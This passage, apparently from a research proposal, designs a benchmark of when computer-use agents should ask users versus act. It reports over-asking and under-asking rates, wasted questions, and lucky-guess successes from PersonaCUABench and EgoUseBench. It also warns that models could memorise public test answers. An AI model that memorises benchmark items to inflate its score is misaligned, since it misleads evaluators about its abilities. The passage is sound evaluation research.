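| 75 to 25 | 0.75, act | 1.5, act | 15, ask |
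| 50 to 50 | 1.5, act | 3, ask | 30, ask |

An agent that asked whenever it predicted disagreement would behave the same way in every column. A good agent would almost never ask in the left column, ask only when opinion is evenly split in the middle column, and start asking at a 95 to 5 split in the right column.

Researchers could test whether the signal itself helps by running the same agent with no prediction, with its own prediction, and with the true survey result. If even the true result doesn't reduce the time users lose, better predictions won't either. If the true result helps but the agent's prediction doesn't, the prediction needs work.

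### Counting the two errors separately

The over-asking rate is the share of runs in the "act" cells where the agent asked, and the under-asking rate is the share of runs in the "ask" cells where it didn't. Neither is enough alone, because an agent can bring the first to zero by never asking and the second to zero by always asking. Adding them together hides how much more time one error can lose than the other. A needless question about a 3-minute mistake at a 95-to-5 split wastes 1.85 minutes, while a missing question about a 60-minute mistake at a 50-to-50 split loses 28 on average. The test should therefore report the minutes lost to each error as well as how often it happens.

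Agents can ask too rarely and still ask needless questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that use a computer for simulated people with different habits. Users often left out a requirement when they wanted information, and only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked anything in more than 5% of those runs (23.0% and 11.8%). Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% were unrelated to the user's requirements. Counting questions alone would show that the agents rarely interrupted users, but not that about three quarters of their questions were wasted.

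Success rates can also hide under-asking. *EgoUseBench* (2026) has agents choose items on websites for users whose requests are ambiguous. Reviewers examined 78 runs in which four models ended with the right item. In 69 of them, the agent chose while the request could still mean at least two things, and it first received an answer that settled the meaning in only 3. Most of these successes were lucky guesses, and the same agents would have failed users who meant a different item. The proposed test would expose such guesses by drawing users at random and running each case several times.

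### Real users

At least part of the test needs real people, because simulated users answer differently. Tang and colleagues found that people correcting a wrong plan left out the crucial fact far more often than a simulated user did. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14, compared with 0.29 for other runs, so some agents may have lost points for asking a sensible question and relying on the answer.

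The participants should bring their own files, so that they have a reason to care about the result, and let the agent work on a copy, so that a wrong deletion does no harm. They should also judge the outcome themselves, since outsiders can disagree about it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues showed the same conversations to several annotators, who split five to three or six to two on whether the answer was good enough in three of the conversations.

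Sessions should be long enough to show whether people stop reading the agent's questions. Researchers can record how long each answer takes and occasionally include a question where the obvious reply is wrong. Real users are expensive, so most runs will still need simulated ones. Tang and colleagues used their sessions with people to make a simulated user's replies more like human ones, and a few dozen sessions could do the same here.

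Cases about permission need a separate score, because predicting that people would approve is not the same as having permission. Developers will train on any test that becomes well known, so HiL-Bench keeps 100 of its 300 tasks private. A test of predicted disagreement should also keep some of its survey results private, or a model could memorise which questions divide people.
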